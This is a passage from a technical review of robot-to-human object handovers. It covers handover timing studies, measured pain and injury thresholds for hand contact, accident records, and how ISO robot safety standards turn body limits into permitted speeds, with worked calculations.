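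A robot that holds an open gripper in front of a worker would probably create the same pressure as one that holds out a plate, and the gripper may also close on something the worker is still using. Much of the time the reactive robot lost was spent fetching a dish that it could have fetched earlier. So a robot waiting for the bracket could clear the space for it, open its gripper and move to a nearby pose while the worker files.

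People do something similar. Before building the robot, Huang and colleagues watched eight pairs of people unload dishes while the receiver had an extra task. The givers paused 79 times. In 35 of those pauses they held the dish close to their body, ready to pass it, and in only 3 they held it out at the handover position.

In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that both gave and received objects. It carried them in a basket between a storage desk and a person who spent about an hour building and painting a wooden birdhouse. A neural network decided when the robot should approach, stretch out its arm and withdraw. The researchers had trained the network on 565 handovers in which a hidden human operator controlled the robot.

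On recordings of people who were not in its training data, the network predicted the operator's timing with about 98% accuracy. The live results were much worse, with an observer judging 37% of 574 handovers with 16 people to be bad and 46% to be good. About 31% of these handovers went from the person to the robot, and another 15% went both ways. The robot often mistook gluing or painting movements for the start of a handover, and moved in or stretched out its arm too early. The observer noted timing errors with 12 of the 20 participants during assembly and 15 of the 20 during painting. Six people said they had felt rushed or found the robot impatient at times.

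The gap is probably due in part to how the researchers built the recorded test. They labelled the five seconds before each key movement as positive examples and drew a similar number of negative examples from the rest of the hour. Live sessions consisted mostly of ordinary work, so even a low error rate could produce many false starts.

Once the robot began to withdraw its arm, the program stopped monitoring the person, so it did not respond if they then tried to add something to the basket. The observer saw this kind of error with 11 of the 20 participants in the first stage. As in the NVIDIA system, the program committed to a movement while the person might still change their mind.

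When a human operator controlled the robot, each trip took longer on average, but the robot spent less time paused at the person's desk and more at the storage desk. People rated these sessions higher for fluency and trust. Where the robot waited can't fully explain the higher ratings, because these sessions had different participants and the operator also made better decisions. Still, a robot that waits at a distance is less likely to hurry someone than one that waits beside them.

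### The case against keeping the gripper still

A stationary receiver avoids the uncorrected approach, because the person brings the object to the gripper. Yang and colleagues call this simple and practical, but object that it puts the burden on the person, who has to reach the gripper, line the object up with it and hold it there while the gripper closes. Someone with limited movement may be unable to do this, and a worker with a file in the other hand may have to put the file down first.

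The objection is a good one for people who can't reach, but the NVIDIA tests provide little direct evidence that a robot that moves to take the object solves their problem. The researchers chose household objects from a list prioritised by people with ALS, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles, but all six participants came from the laboratory. They waited an average of 10.7 seconds for the arm to approach. A person with weak arms might find it harder to hold up a mug for that long than to move it a little further to a gripper already in place.

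The position of a stationary gripper can also reduce the work. In the baton experiment, Pan and colleagues had the arm wait either hanging down or raised towards the giver. When it was raised, people held the baton closer to horizontal and varied its sideways position and angle less. The arm then moved to take the baton, but a visible, raised gripper that stays still should also show people where to put the object. An engineer could put the gripper beside the worker's usual finishing position before the part is ready and keep it there. It would take up some of the worker's space, though, and the worker could still catch a finger as it closed or feel a pull as it withdrew.

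A person who can put the object on a table doesn't have to hold it still for the robot. In *Hand Over or Place On The Table?*, Phan and Cosgun (2025) had a robot deliver objects to 15 people playing a typing game. People found table delivery more satisfying, safer and more intuitive than direct handover, which made their typing worse. Choi and colleagues compared the same two methods with eight people whose movement was impaired by ALS and found their preferences evenly divided. The robot was the giver in both studies, but a busy worker would probably also rather leave a bracket on a tray than hold it out. The tray doesn't help someone who can't easily reach it.

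A robot can also receive small objects in a basket, as in the birdhouse study. The person can drop something in without a gripper closing near their fingers or pulling against their hand, and the robot can hold the basket within reach of someone who can't get to a table. A basket would not suit a bracket that the robot has to grip at an exact angle, but a shaped tray could hold the part in a known position. If a person can reach neither the tray nor a stationary gripper, the arm needs to come to them. It should approach slowly and stop short of their fingers until they signal that they are ready.

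## What robot contact does to a human hand

A robot that takes objects from people's hands will sometimes touch their fingers. This contact can cause anything from brief discomfort to a fracture, and researchers distinguish several levels of harm in between. Pain onset is when pressure starts to feel slightly painful, and maximum bearable pain is when the person can't stand any more. Bruises and swellings are the mildest blunt injuries and don't break the skin. Cuts do, and the worst contacts damage muscle, tendon and bone.

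There is less evidence on the more serious injuries. Several hundred volunteers have let researchers press or strike them until it hurt slightly, but only a few dozen have continued until they could bear no more or had a bruise. To study cuts and fractures, researchers have used dead tissue, mostly from pigs and chickens.

### How much force hurts

Engineers mostly take their limits for robot contact with the body from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization for robots that work next to people. The limits began with a literature search by the German accident insurers' research institute, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. The University of Mainz then measured pain thresholds at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).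 A device slowly pressed an aluminium block, 14 millimetres square with rounded edges, into the skin until the person felt pain. The Mainz team did not test brief impacts, for which ISO/TS 15066 doubles the limits for slow pressing.

The Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, has since tested impacts directly. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) covers 112 volunteers and 28 places on the body. To imitate clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the skin at 1 millimetre per second. The volunteer pressed a switch when it began to hurt, and the probe sprang back. To imitate impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms swung into the body part a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". The researchers took the midpoint between the last two impacts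 as the threshold. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

About 40 people took the hand tests with a blunt probe, a foam disc 3 centimetres across. The table shows the average and the 75th percentile of the force at which their pain began. Behrens and colleagues propose the 75th percentile as the limit.

| Place on the hand | Clamping, average | Clamping, 75th percentile | Impact, average | Impact, 75th percentile |
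|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad of the forefinger | 123 N | 151 N | 306 N | 391 N |
| End joint of the forefinger | 126 N | 157 N | 310 N | 375 N |
| Ball of the thumb | 100 N | 121 N | 223 N | 265 N |
| Palm | 118 N | 146 N | 283 N | 332 N |
| Back of the hand | 114 N | 145 N | 209 N | 252 N |

A force of 100 newtons is roughly the weight of 10 kilograms. The 75th percentiles for impacts are 1.7 to 2.6 times those for clamping, so doubling the clamping values looks reasonable for most of the hand and slightly high for the back of it.

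It is easy to misread the 75th percentile as a force that spares three-quarters of people. It is the force at which three-quarters of them already feel pain. For blunt clamping on the pad of the forefinger, the curve that Behrens and colleagues fitted to their data works out at roughly

share of people in pain = 1 / (1 + (100 / F)^2.7),

where F is the force in newtons. About 13% of people feel pain at 50 newtons, a quarter at 67, half at 100 and three-quarters at 151. ISO/TS 15066 uses the same percentile, so a robot that reaches such a limit would hurt most of the people it touches, though only slightly. If an engineer wants nearly everyone to feel only pressure when a gripper closes on a fingertip, the closing force has to stay well below 50 newtons.

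### The disputed pressure values

The Mainz and Magdeburg results differ sharply on pressure, which is force divided by the area it acts on. To check their method, the IFF researchers tested a control group of 11 people with the same aluminium block and the same kind of device that the Mainz researchers had used. At the palm, the 90th percentile for pain onset was 356 newtons per square centimetre in the Mainz data and 81 in the control group. At the back of the hand, where little soft tissue covers the bone, the two figures were much closer, at 279 and 238.

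The forces at which people felt pain differed far less between the two laboratories than the pressures did. This suggests that the laboratories measured or calculated pressure differently, not simply that the Mainz volunteers were tougher. One possible cause is that the pressure-sensing film did not cover the block's rounded edges, so both teams had to estimate the missing values. Behrens and colleagues started a computer simulation to check their own estimates but ran out of money for it.

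In an earlier project report, *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) wrote that they did not believe the Mainz limits represented people's pain thresholds. For a clamped palm, they recommended lowering the limit from 260 newtons per square centimetre to 70. Their control group of 11 would be weak evidence on its own, but two Korean experiments also point to a lower value. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 men and found a 90th percentile pain threshold of 146 at the palm. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 men in their twenties and found 75th percentiles of 75 and 88 for their two palms. An engineer who uses the limit of 260 for the palm is probably allowing about three times too much pressure.

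### Why shape matters

The force at which a blow starts to hurt can vary widely with the shape of the object, even at the same part of the body. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 with a pendulum carrying either a wedge with a 5-millimetre edge radius or a cylinder with a 40-millimetre radius. At the shoulder muscle, the 75th percentile for pain onset was 168 newtons with the wedge and 272 with the cylinder. At the thigh, the two values were closer, at 255 and 311 newtons.

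The IFF figure for the shoulder muscle is 115 newtons, lower than both, even though the test used a soft foam disc. The IFF researchers strapped the arm in place, while the Korean volunteers' arms could swing back. The groups also differed in age and sex. A force threshold is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the contact used to measure it.

Behrens and Pliske explain the effect of shape by the way the nervous system adds up pain signals. Signals from the nerve endings meet at a point in the spinal cord, which passes them on only when their sum crosses a threshold. A small contact can cross it with a few strong signals, and a large contact with many weak ones. In a simplified model, the force that causes pain at first grows in proportion to the contact area. Above a certain area, it stays constant:

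F = p × A for small areas, and F = F_max for larger ones,

where p is the pressure threshold, A the area and F_max the force threshold for a blunt contact.

For a clamped fingertip, Behrens and colleagues propose limits of 70 newtons per square centimetre and 150 newtons, so the pressure limit is reached first when the contact area is below about 2.1 square centimetres. A flat gripper pad pressing on 1 square centimetre of a fingertip would reach the pain limit at about 70 newtons, or less if the pressure is uneven. If the rim of the pad catches the finger, the contact area is smaller and the force must be lower. The model can't be applied to a bare metal corner, because the IFF researchers treat contacts of about half a square centimetre as sharp, and the smaller of the two probes used to set these limits covered nearly 2 square centimetres.

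Manufacturers give collaborative robots rounded casings, but Zanella and colleagues point out that an attached gripper or tool can make the contact area much smaller. When the robot takes the worker's bracket, its leading surface may also change from gripper pads, which an engineer can make wide and soft, to the bracket's burred edge.

### Edges and points

Ethics committees would not let researchers cut volunteers to find a limit, so Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used substitutes for the hand. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), they dropped weights onto pig dew claws, which resemble human fingers in structure, and onto chicken drumsticks. The claw or drumstick lay on a firm base, as a finger would if a robot pinned it to a bench. Each weight had an aluminium tip, which was either a wedge, a pointed corner or a sheet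 1.5 millimetres thick. The group made 351 impacts on pig claws and 117 on drumsticks, at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second.

The pointed corner cut pig skin at an average peak force of 496 newtons, the sheet at 860 and the wedge at 1,279. The same three tips cut chicken skin at averages of 78, 94 and 93 newtons. Human skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 millimetres thick, which is thicker than chicken skin and within the range for pigs, but heat treatment at the slaughterhouse toughens pig skin. The human values therefore probably lie between the two, and for the pointed corner the pig value is more than six times the chicken value. The chicken results are enough to show that a limit for blunt contact can't protect against edges, because all three tips cut the skin at less than 100 newtons on average and the proposed blunt limit for a clamped fingertip is 150.

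Kirschner and colleagues then tried two realistic tasks, in which a robot arm drove a screwdriver or a circuit board into pig claws tied against a wooden wall. The arm's effective mass, meaning its mass as felt at the point of impact, was 1.5 kilograms with the screwdriver and 1.9 kilograms with the circuit board. At 0.1 metres per second, the screwdriver hit the bone 16 times and left 8 imprints. At 0.2 metres per second, the circuit board hit it 13 times and left 13 imprints. Neither object cut the skin, but with so few contacts, the true rate of cuts could still be as high as 17% for the screwdriver and 21% for the circuit board.

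These speeds are fast enough to be practical for a handover. At 0.1 metres per second, the last 15 centimetres of the NVIDIA robot's approach would take 1.5 seconds.

A hand in free space can move away from a blow. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps by swinging one pendulum, representing the robot, into another that carried part of a pig's foot. They made 720 impacts with the same three tips. The robot's pendulum had an effective mass of 3 to 9 kilograms. The other's was 2.6 or 6.4 kilograms, to represent a lighter or heavier hand and arm. The table gives the share of impacts that cut the skin, first for the lighter arm and then for the heavier one.

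| Tip | Up to 2 m/s | Below 1 m/s | Below 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 20% / 32% | 0% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
| Pointed corner | 54% / 63% | 25% / 32% | 0% / 17% |
| Thin sheet | 41% / 40% | 6% / 6% | 0% / 0% |

Kirschner and colleagues describe the risk of injury below 0.5 metres per second as low. That fits the results for the wedge and the sheet, but the pointed corner still cut the skin in one impact in six when the arm was heavier. A screwdriver or an unfinished bracket carried by a robot is more like the pointed corner than the wedge or the sheet.

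Being free to move still made a large difference. Injuring the free feet took more than double the robot mass and speed needed to injure the clamped claws, which the tips easily cut at 0.25 metres per second and above. The wedge and the sheet did less damage to the back of the foot than to the claws, and tendon and bone injuries occurred only near the tips of the claws, where the skin is thin and stretched over the bone. In a handover, the fingertips are usually the part of the hand closest to the gripper.

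The results from both experiments are rough. The clamped tests repeated each condition only three times, and the researchers did no statistical analysis in either study. Dead tissue can't show a bruise reliably, so some of the "imprints" might have been painful injuries in a living hand. All the impacts were straight on, so neither experiment tested an edge sliding across skin, as would happen if the robot pulled the bracket away while the worker's fingers were still on the burr.

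### Is pain the right limit?

Pain onset is a cautious limit for blunt contact. None of the IFF volunteers had slight skin damage or worse. Behrens and colleagues cite earlier findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain. They expect limits based on pain to make robots slow, and they want researchers and standards bodies to discuss whether to allow higher limits.

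Han and colleagues go further and recommend a limit based on maximum bearable pain. The 40 men in their 2022 experiment let a probe clamp them past the onset of pain until they could bear no more. The 75th percentile of force was 75 to 157 newtons at pain onset, depending on the site on the hand, and 320 to 529 newtons at the bearable maximum. A few of the men had redness or minor bruising, and none needed hospital treatment. Han and colleagues conclude that a higher limit could make robots more productive at little extra risk.

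This conclusion is too strong for fingers. The force sensor had a permitted range of only 500 newtons, so the highest fingertip values are doubtful. The men were also young and healthy, and they knew the test would stop when they asked, whereas a worker whose finger is in a gripper may not be able to stop it.

Bone strength is a more serious problem. Kirschner and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers clamped the fingers of dead bodies in car windows. Most fractures began between 1,011 and 2,129 newtons, but outliers were as low as 291. Living fingers in a gripper may break at different forces. Still, the weakest finger in the experiment broke at a force that many of the young men could bear. Damage to the knuckles can also have lasting consequences. *Injury risk of interphalangeal and metacarpophalangeal joints under impact loading* describes injuries to the large and middle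 knuckles as particularly disabling, and notes that standards for protecting hands from blunt impact are not based on measured probabilities of tissue damage.

In a 2023 study, Behrens, Pliske, Piatek and their colleagues struck 22 volunteers at four places on the hand and arm, raising the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. They then compared existing limits based on pain onset with the load that would injure a quarter of people, and found that the limits gave suitable protection at only some of the four places.

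The contact limit should also depend on how often contact happens. DGUV describes two criteria, the pain threshold and the onset of minor injury, and bases the choice between them on the collision risk in the application. A small bruise may be tolerable if a robot arm bumps into someone once in several years. But a robot that takes parts from people's hands puts its gripper next to their fingers hundreds of times a day, and a worker who got a bruise every week would reasonably object. Pain onset is the better limit for such a robot, with a separate rule for edges.

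### People and situations outside the data

The volunteers in these experiments were healthier than many people who will use robots. The IFF accepted only people of working age and excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications. Both experiments by Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, and all their participants were men under 33. None of the experiments included children or frail older people. Someone with arthritis, thin skin or reduced feeling in the fingers might be hurt at a lower force or notice the contact too late.

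Impact data for living hands are especially scarce. Han and colleagues left hands out of their 2024 impact tests because the protruding bones could fracture. The available data come mainly from the 40 people in the IFF's main hand tests and the 22 in its bruising study. The IFF tests also covered only a few points on the hand, and pain thresholds can vary considerably within a small area. A gripper closing around an object is likely to catch the side of a finger, but the IFF tested the pad and end joint of the forefinger.

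Clamping in the laboratory was also gentler than an accident would be. The IFF probe advanced at 1 millimetre per second and sprang back as soon as the person felt pain. A gripper usually closes much faster and may keep squeezing until the program opens it. An engineer can use the laboratory values to limit the force, but not to determine how long a finger can stay trapped at that force without harm. A gripper that opens as soon as it meets unexpected resistance would be closer to the experimental conditions.

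### What accident records show

In July 2022, a chess-playing robot in Moscow gripped a boy's finger during a tournament and broke it. Russian chess officials said he had reached for the board before the robot finished its turn. The robot was picking up pieces from a surface within the child's reach, much like an arm that collects brackets from a bench. The setup seems to have been safe only if the child waited, and apparently nothing stopped the gripper from closing when he didn't. No set of pain data covers children his age.

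Workplace records contain many more cases but much less detail. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator. The yearly total ranged from 27 to 49, and more than 95% of the accidents happened in manufacturing. The count includes all kinds of work with robots, most of which probably did not involve passing objects.

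In 2024, Sanders and colleagues studied reports of severe injuries involving robots that US employers had submitted to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, analyses of OSHA data show that severe finger injuries, including amputations, are common in accidents with stationary robots, and that pinching is among the most frequent causes. This supports the concern about trapped fingers, but it doesn't show how many of the robots were collaborative arms rather than heavy industrial machines.

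The reports leave out most of the injuries that a handover would be likely to cause. According to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, they cover amputations, the loss of an eye and injuries that require a hospital stay, and they come from only 32 of 54 US states and territories. They would not include a pinch, a bruise, a shallow cut or a broken finger that a doctor splinted without a hospital stay. Layne's 2023 study of robot-related deaths in the United States is even less informative about finger injuries.

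The larger gap is that nobody counts handovers. To calculate the risk of one handover, an engineer would need to divide the number of injuries by the number of handovers. Korean workers might have handed objects to robots a million times or a billion times during the years covered by the published total of 369 accidents. The risk per handover would differ by a factor of a thousand between those cases, and the total is consistent with both. For the same reason, the records can't show whether robots that wait for an offer injure fewer people than robots that take objects.

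A factory could collect the missing figures itself. The robot's controller can log every time the gripper closes near a person, and workers can report every pinch, including those that leave no mark. After 10,000 handovers without a pinch, the factory could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. That figure would apply only to that robot, task and group of workers, but it would be more useful for setting up their bench than any national accident total.

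## How safety standards turn body limits into speed limits

A robot's controller can limit how fast the arm moves, how hard it presses and how close it comes to a person. International standards give engineers rules for deriving these limits from the pain measurements. The rules suit some parts of a handover better than others, and two careful engineers applying them to the same arm can get speed limits that differ by a factor of more than four.

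### From a technical specification to a standard

ISO first published ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, in 2016 as a supplement to ISO 10218, its two-part safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the engineers who combine a robot with a gripper, parts and a workplace. ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification, which carries less weight than a standard, and ISO warned in it that it expected the contact limits to change in later editions.

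New editions of both parts came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), took over most of the specification's requirements and dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the workpiece and the task program as well as the arm and gripper. An engineer at the assembly bench therefore can't rely on a certificate for the arm alone, and has to assess the arm together with the burred bracket it carries and the worker it takes the bracket from.

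*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts clause by clause. The formulas for keeping a robot at a distance from people are now in a normative annex, which integrators must follow to comply with the standard. The force and pressure limits are in an informative annex, which is formally only guidance. Since the main text refers to these limits, an integrator would still need a good reason to ignore them.

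The limits are the same as in 2016. Zanella and colleagues also found that the new edition keeps the same methods for calculating contact, so the hand values and speeds below apply to both texts. But integrators must now state in the instruction handbook the effective masses, contact areas and body limits they used, which lets an employer check the calculation.

Before calculating anything, the integrator has to work out which contacts could happen. Under the 2016 text, these include unintended but reasonably foreseeable contacts, such as those caused by a reflex or a lapse of concentration. The integrator also has to consider the effects of repeated contact. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, describes a case that could also occur with the bracket on the bench, in which a robot plans a grasp from an old estimate of an object's position and a hand enters the workspace before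 the robot carries out the grasp.

### Standing still, keeping away and limiting contact

Under monitored standstill, the arm keeps its power on but must not move, and a safety function checks that it doesn't. The 2016 text calls this a "safety-rated monitored stop". Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm move near people as long as it stops before anyone can touch it. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps the force and pressure below the body limits. The standard also covers hand guiding, where a person steers the arm directly, but that has little use in a handover.

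For speed and separation monitoring, the engineer calculates a protective separation distance. This is the shortest distance that may remain between a person and any hazardous part of the robot that is still moving. It is the sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example in the table uses invented but plausible numbers. The arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react to a person and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, engineers normally assume the person is walking straight towards the robot at a brisk 1.6 metres per second.

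| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 64 cm |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 5 cm |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 7.5 cm |
| C | Distance a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 10 cm |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 4 cm |
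| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's position | 1 cm |

The total is 91.5 centimetres, and most of it comes from the person's movement. Slowing the arm reduces the distance, but even a very slow arm that can stop almost instantly has to stop about 31 centimetres away, because the person could cover 16 centimetres during the reaction time and the last three terms don't shrink when the arm slows down.

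A gripper that moves into a person's hand must reduce its distance from the person to zero. A reactive receiver can therefore use separation monitoring while it waits and early in its approach, but it must rely on force limiting for the rest. In the NVIDIA system, for example, the whole 15-centimetre final movement would fall inside the 31-centimetre limit.

A robot that waits for the handover can hold its arm under monitored standstill while the person brings the object, which removes the risk of the arm hitting the hand. The gripper could still close on a finger, so the engineer has to limit its force or make the opening too small for a finger to get in. The arm then has to carry the object away. A worker at a bench is likely to stay within 91.5 centimetres of the arm, so it would have to either wait for them to step back or withdraw slowly under force limiting.

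A tray can avoid all contact between the worker and the arm. If it stands about a metre from where the worker normally works, the worker can put the bracket in it and go back to filing, and the arm can collect the bracket under separation monitoring. The arm can also move fast when nobody is near. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring or ordinary fencing to remain the better choice for many applications that need higher speeds.

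The 2025 edition also introduces Class I for small, weak robots, which covers arms with a mass of up to 10 kilograms, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 0.25 metres per second. Their safety functions need not be as reliable as those of stronger robots. The force limit is well chosen for handovers because it is about the level at which one person in eight starts to feel pain in a clamped fingertip.

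### From a force limit to a speed limit

To turn a force limit into a speed, ISO uses a simple model of a collision. A robot with effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a hand with effective mass m_H, which is at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them stands for the soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues set out the steps:

1. The robot touches the hand and the spring begins to compress. The hand speeds up and the robot slows down until both move at the same speed. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force on the hand is at its highest.
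2. Momentum is conserved, so the common speed is m_R × v / (m_R + m_H).
3. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass and 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.
4. This energy is in the spring. A spring compressed by a force F stores F²/(2k).
5. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed at which the peak force just reaches the limit: v = F / √(μk).

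ISO derives the same formula by assuming that the robot and hand don't bounce apart. Critics have questioned that assumption, since real collisions fall between a perfect bounce and none. Zanella and colleagues argue that the assumption doesn't affect the limit, because the peak force occurs before any bounce begins.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the ISO values for each part of the body. Hands and fingers have a clamping force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. For a brief impact, ISO doubles the force limit to 280 newtons.

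The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. Suppose the moving parts of the arm at the bench weigh 12 kilograms, and the gripper and bracket together weigh 1.5. The effective mass is then 12/2 + 1.5 = 7.5 kilograms, and the calculation for a brief impact on a free hand is:

1/μ = 1/0.6 + 1/7.5 = 1.8, so μ = 0.556 kg

v = 280 / √(0.556 × 75,000) = 1.37 m/s

The energy stored in the hand is 280² / (2 × 75,000) = 0.52 joules, about the energy of a 100-gram apple that has fallen half a metre.

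A speed of 1.37 metres per second is about twice the fastest average speed that Pan and colleagues used for their robot with the bear's head, so the formula hardly restricts a handover with a blunt gripper and a hand that can move freely. But v is the relative speed of the robot and the hand. People in that experiment moved the ring at an average of 0.64 metres per second. If a worker brings the bracket forward at that speed, the arm may move towards them at only 0.73 metres per second.

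A part of the body other than the hand may also set the limit. With the same robot, the formula gives 1.27 metres per second for the forearm and 0.70 for the chest, which is much heavier and can't move out of the way as easily. For the face, the undoubled limit of 65 newtons gives 0.14. If the worker might lean over the bench to look at the part, the engineer must either plan for those lower speeds or keep the robot's arm out of that space. The 2025 edition requires a specific assessment of contact with the head and face.

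### Edges and trapped hands

For small contact areas, the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. ISO limits pressure on the palm to 260 newtons per square centimetre during clamping and twice that, 520, during a brief impact. For a brief impact, the pressure limit is therefore stricter than the 280-newton force limit when the contact area is below about 0.54 square centimetres.

Now suppose the arm is carrying the bracket and its edge touches the palm along a strip 1 centimetre long and 1 millimetre wide. The area is 0.1 square centimetres, so the permitted force is only 52 newtons, and the permitted speed falls from 1.37 to 0.25 metres per second. If the pressure limit is instead set at double the 70 newtons per square centimetre that Behrens and Pliske recommended for clamping, the permitted force is 14 newtons and the permitted speed is 0.07 metres per second.

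Zanella and colleagues point out that the permitted speed rises in proportion to the contact area. For the hand, this holds only while pressure is the stricter limit. Once the contact area exceeds 0.54 square centimetres, a wider pad still makes contact more comfortable but can't raise the permitted speed above 1.37.

These edge speeds show how quickly the limit falls, but they do not justify carrying a sharp part at 0.25 metres per second, because the specification covers only blunt contact and requires integrators to avoid contact with sharp objects. Slowing the robot may also not be enough, since a worker whose hand is moving at 0.64 metres per second would hit the edge too fast even if the arm were standing still. Removing the burr, covering the edge or gripping the bracket so that the edge faces away from the person would all protect the person better than a lower speed limit.

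The permitted speed is lower when the hand can't move away. At 1.37 metres per second, the robot has about 7 joules of kinetic energy, but only 0.52 joules go into the tissue of a free hand because the hand is light and the robot knocks it aside. If the hand is resting against the bench or a vice, nearly all the energy goes into the tissue. Zanella and colleagues represent this by treating the hand's mass as infinite, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's full 7.5 kilograms. The permitted speed for a peak of 280 newtons is then 280 / √(7.5 × 75,000) = 0.37 metres per second. With the clamping limit of 140 newtons, it is 0.19 metres per second.

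| Contact with the hand | Permitted peak force | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Free hand, blunt surface | 280 N | 1.37 m/s |
| Free hand, narrow edge, ISO pressure limit | 52 N | 0.25 m/s |
| Free hand, narrow edge, limit based on Behrens and Pliske | 14 N | 0.07 m/s |
| Trapped hand, blunt surface, impact limit | 280 N | 0.37 m/s |
| Trapped hand, blunt surface, clamping limit | 140 N | 0.19 m/s |

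For a trapped hand, ISO's model lowers the permitted force but doesn't account for the change in mass in its collision formula. With a limit of 140 newtons and a 0.6-kilogram hand, the formula gives a speed of 0.69 metres per second. By the trapped-hand calculation, a robot moving at that speed would press on the hand with a peak force of about 515 newtons. At 1.37 metres per second, the peak would be about 1,030 newtons, around the force at which most of the finger fractures in the car-window experiment began. These forces are rough estimates because real tissue doesn't behave like a perfect spring, but ISO's formula clearly underestimates the force on a trapped hand.

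A free hand can also become trapped. After the impact in the first example, the hand would be moving at about 1.27 metres per second and would reach a vice 10 centimetres away in less than a tenth of a second. The robot arm would probably still be following it. The speed limit for a trapped hand is therefore the safer choice for a handover close to the bench, even if the hand is in the air when contact begins.

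### One collision, several permitted speeds

The most damaging criticism of ISO/TS 15066 is that its definitions of transient and quasi-static contact leave out some collisions. It first separates the two only by whether the body part can move away, but later adds that transient contact is short and quasi-static contact lasts for an extended time. If a robot strikes a hand lying on the bench, detects the collision and pulls back at once, the contact fits neither of these fuller definitions, because it is short but the hand couldn't recoil.

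Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, worked through the possible readings of this case with four commercial arms. One engineer might treat the contact as transient because it is short, and use a 0.6-kilogram hand in the formula. Another might also treat it as transient but give the hand infinite mass because it is trapped. A third might replace the robot's standard effective mass with one calculated for its exact posture. Others might skip the formula and lower the speed until the measured force meets the limit, which could be either 140 or 280 newtons.

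Treating the hand as free gave speeds of 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second, depending on the arm, while treating it as trapped gave 0.28 to 0.40 metres per second. The published speeds are about 8% lower than the formula gives for the stated limit of 280 newtons, and they fit a limit of 260 newtons much better. This doesn't affect the comparison, because the difference is the same for every reading.

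The group then drove the arms into a device that measures collision forces. They didn't test the highest speeds because they expected forces above the device's 500-newton limit. At the trapped-hand speeds, the peak force should have been 280 newtons at most. With the contact point near the middle of the arm's working area, the four arms reached 289, 316, 368 and 427 newtons. Further out, they reached between 228 and 292 newtons. Moving the contact point changed the force by 61 to 135 newtons at the same speed, and nothing in the formula accounts for this.

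So even the strictest version of the formula was too lenient for each of the four arms in at least one position. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that engineers should not use it to predict the force of a short collision with a trapped hand. They suggest a usable model would also need to include how soon the robot detects contact and how far it travels while braking, since its motors can keep pushing after the first touch. For the back and shoulders, however, the formula mostly overestimated the force and would have slowed the robot for no benefit.

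They propose replacing the two disputed terms with separate descriptions of whether the body part can move and how long the force lasts. They also suggest publishing maps of the forces each robot produces at different speeds and positions, to give engineers a realistic starting point for their own measurements. They estimate that without a map, finding the permitted speeds for three contact points and two body parts takes more than five hours. An integrator may have to repeat that work after even a small change to the workplace.

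The 2025 edition doesn't seem to have ended the disagreement. According to Hartmann and colleagues, quasi-static contact is still contact in which the body part can't recoil. By that description, the clamping limit applies to a trapped hand however short the contact is. But Zanella and colleagues, writing after the new edition came out, describe transient contact as contact lasting less than half a second.

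For a robot that picks up parts from a bench, the engineer should use the stricter reading, which assumes a trapped hand and a limit of 140 newtons. With the arm in the worked example, that means starting at 0.19 metres per second and lowering the speed if the measured force is too high. At 0.19 metres per second, the last 15 centimetres would take 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds at 1.37 metres per second.

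### How heavy is a moving arm?

The rule of taking half the moving mass plus the load is only an approximation. A robot arm feels heavier or lighter at the gripper depending on its posture and on the direction of the impact, much as a door is easier to push at the handle than near the hinge. Engineers with a full model of the arm can calculate the effective mass in a given direction:

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

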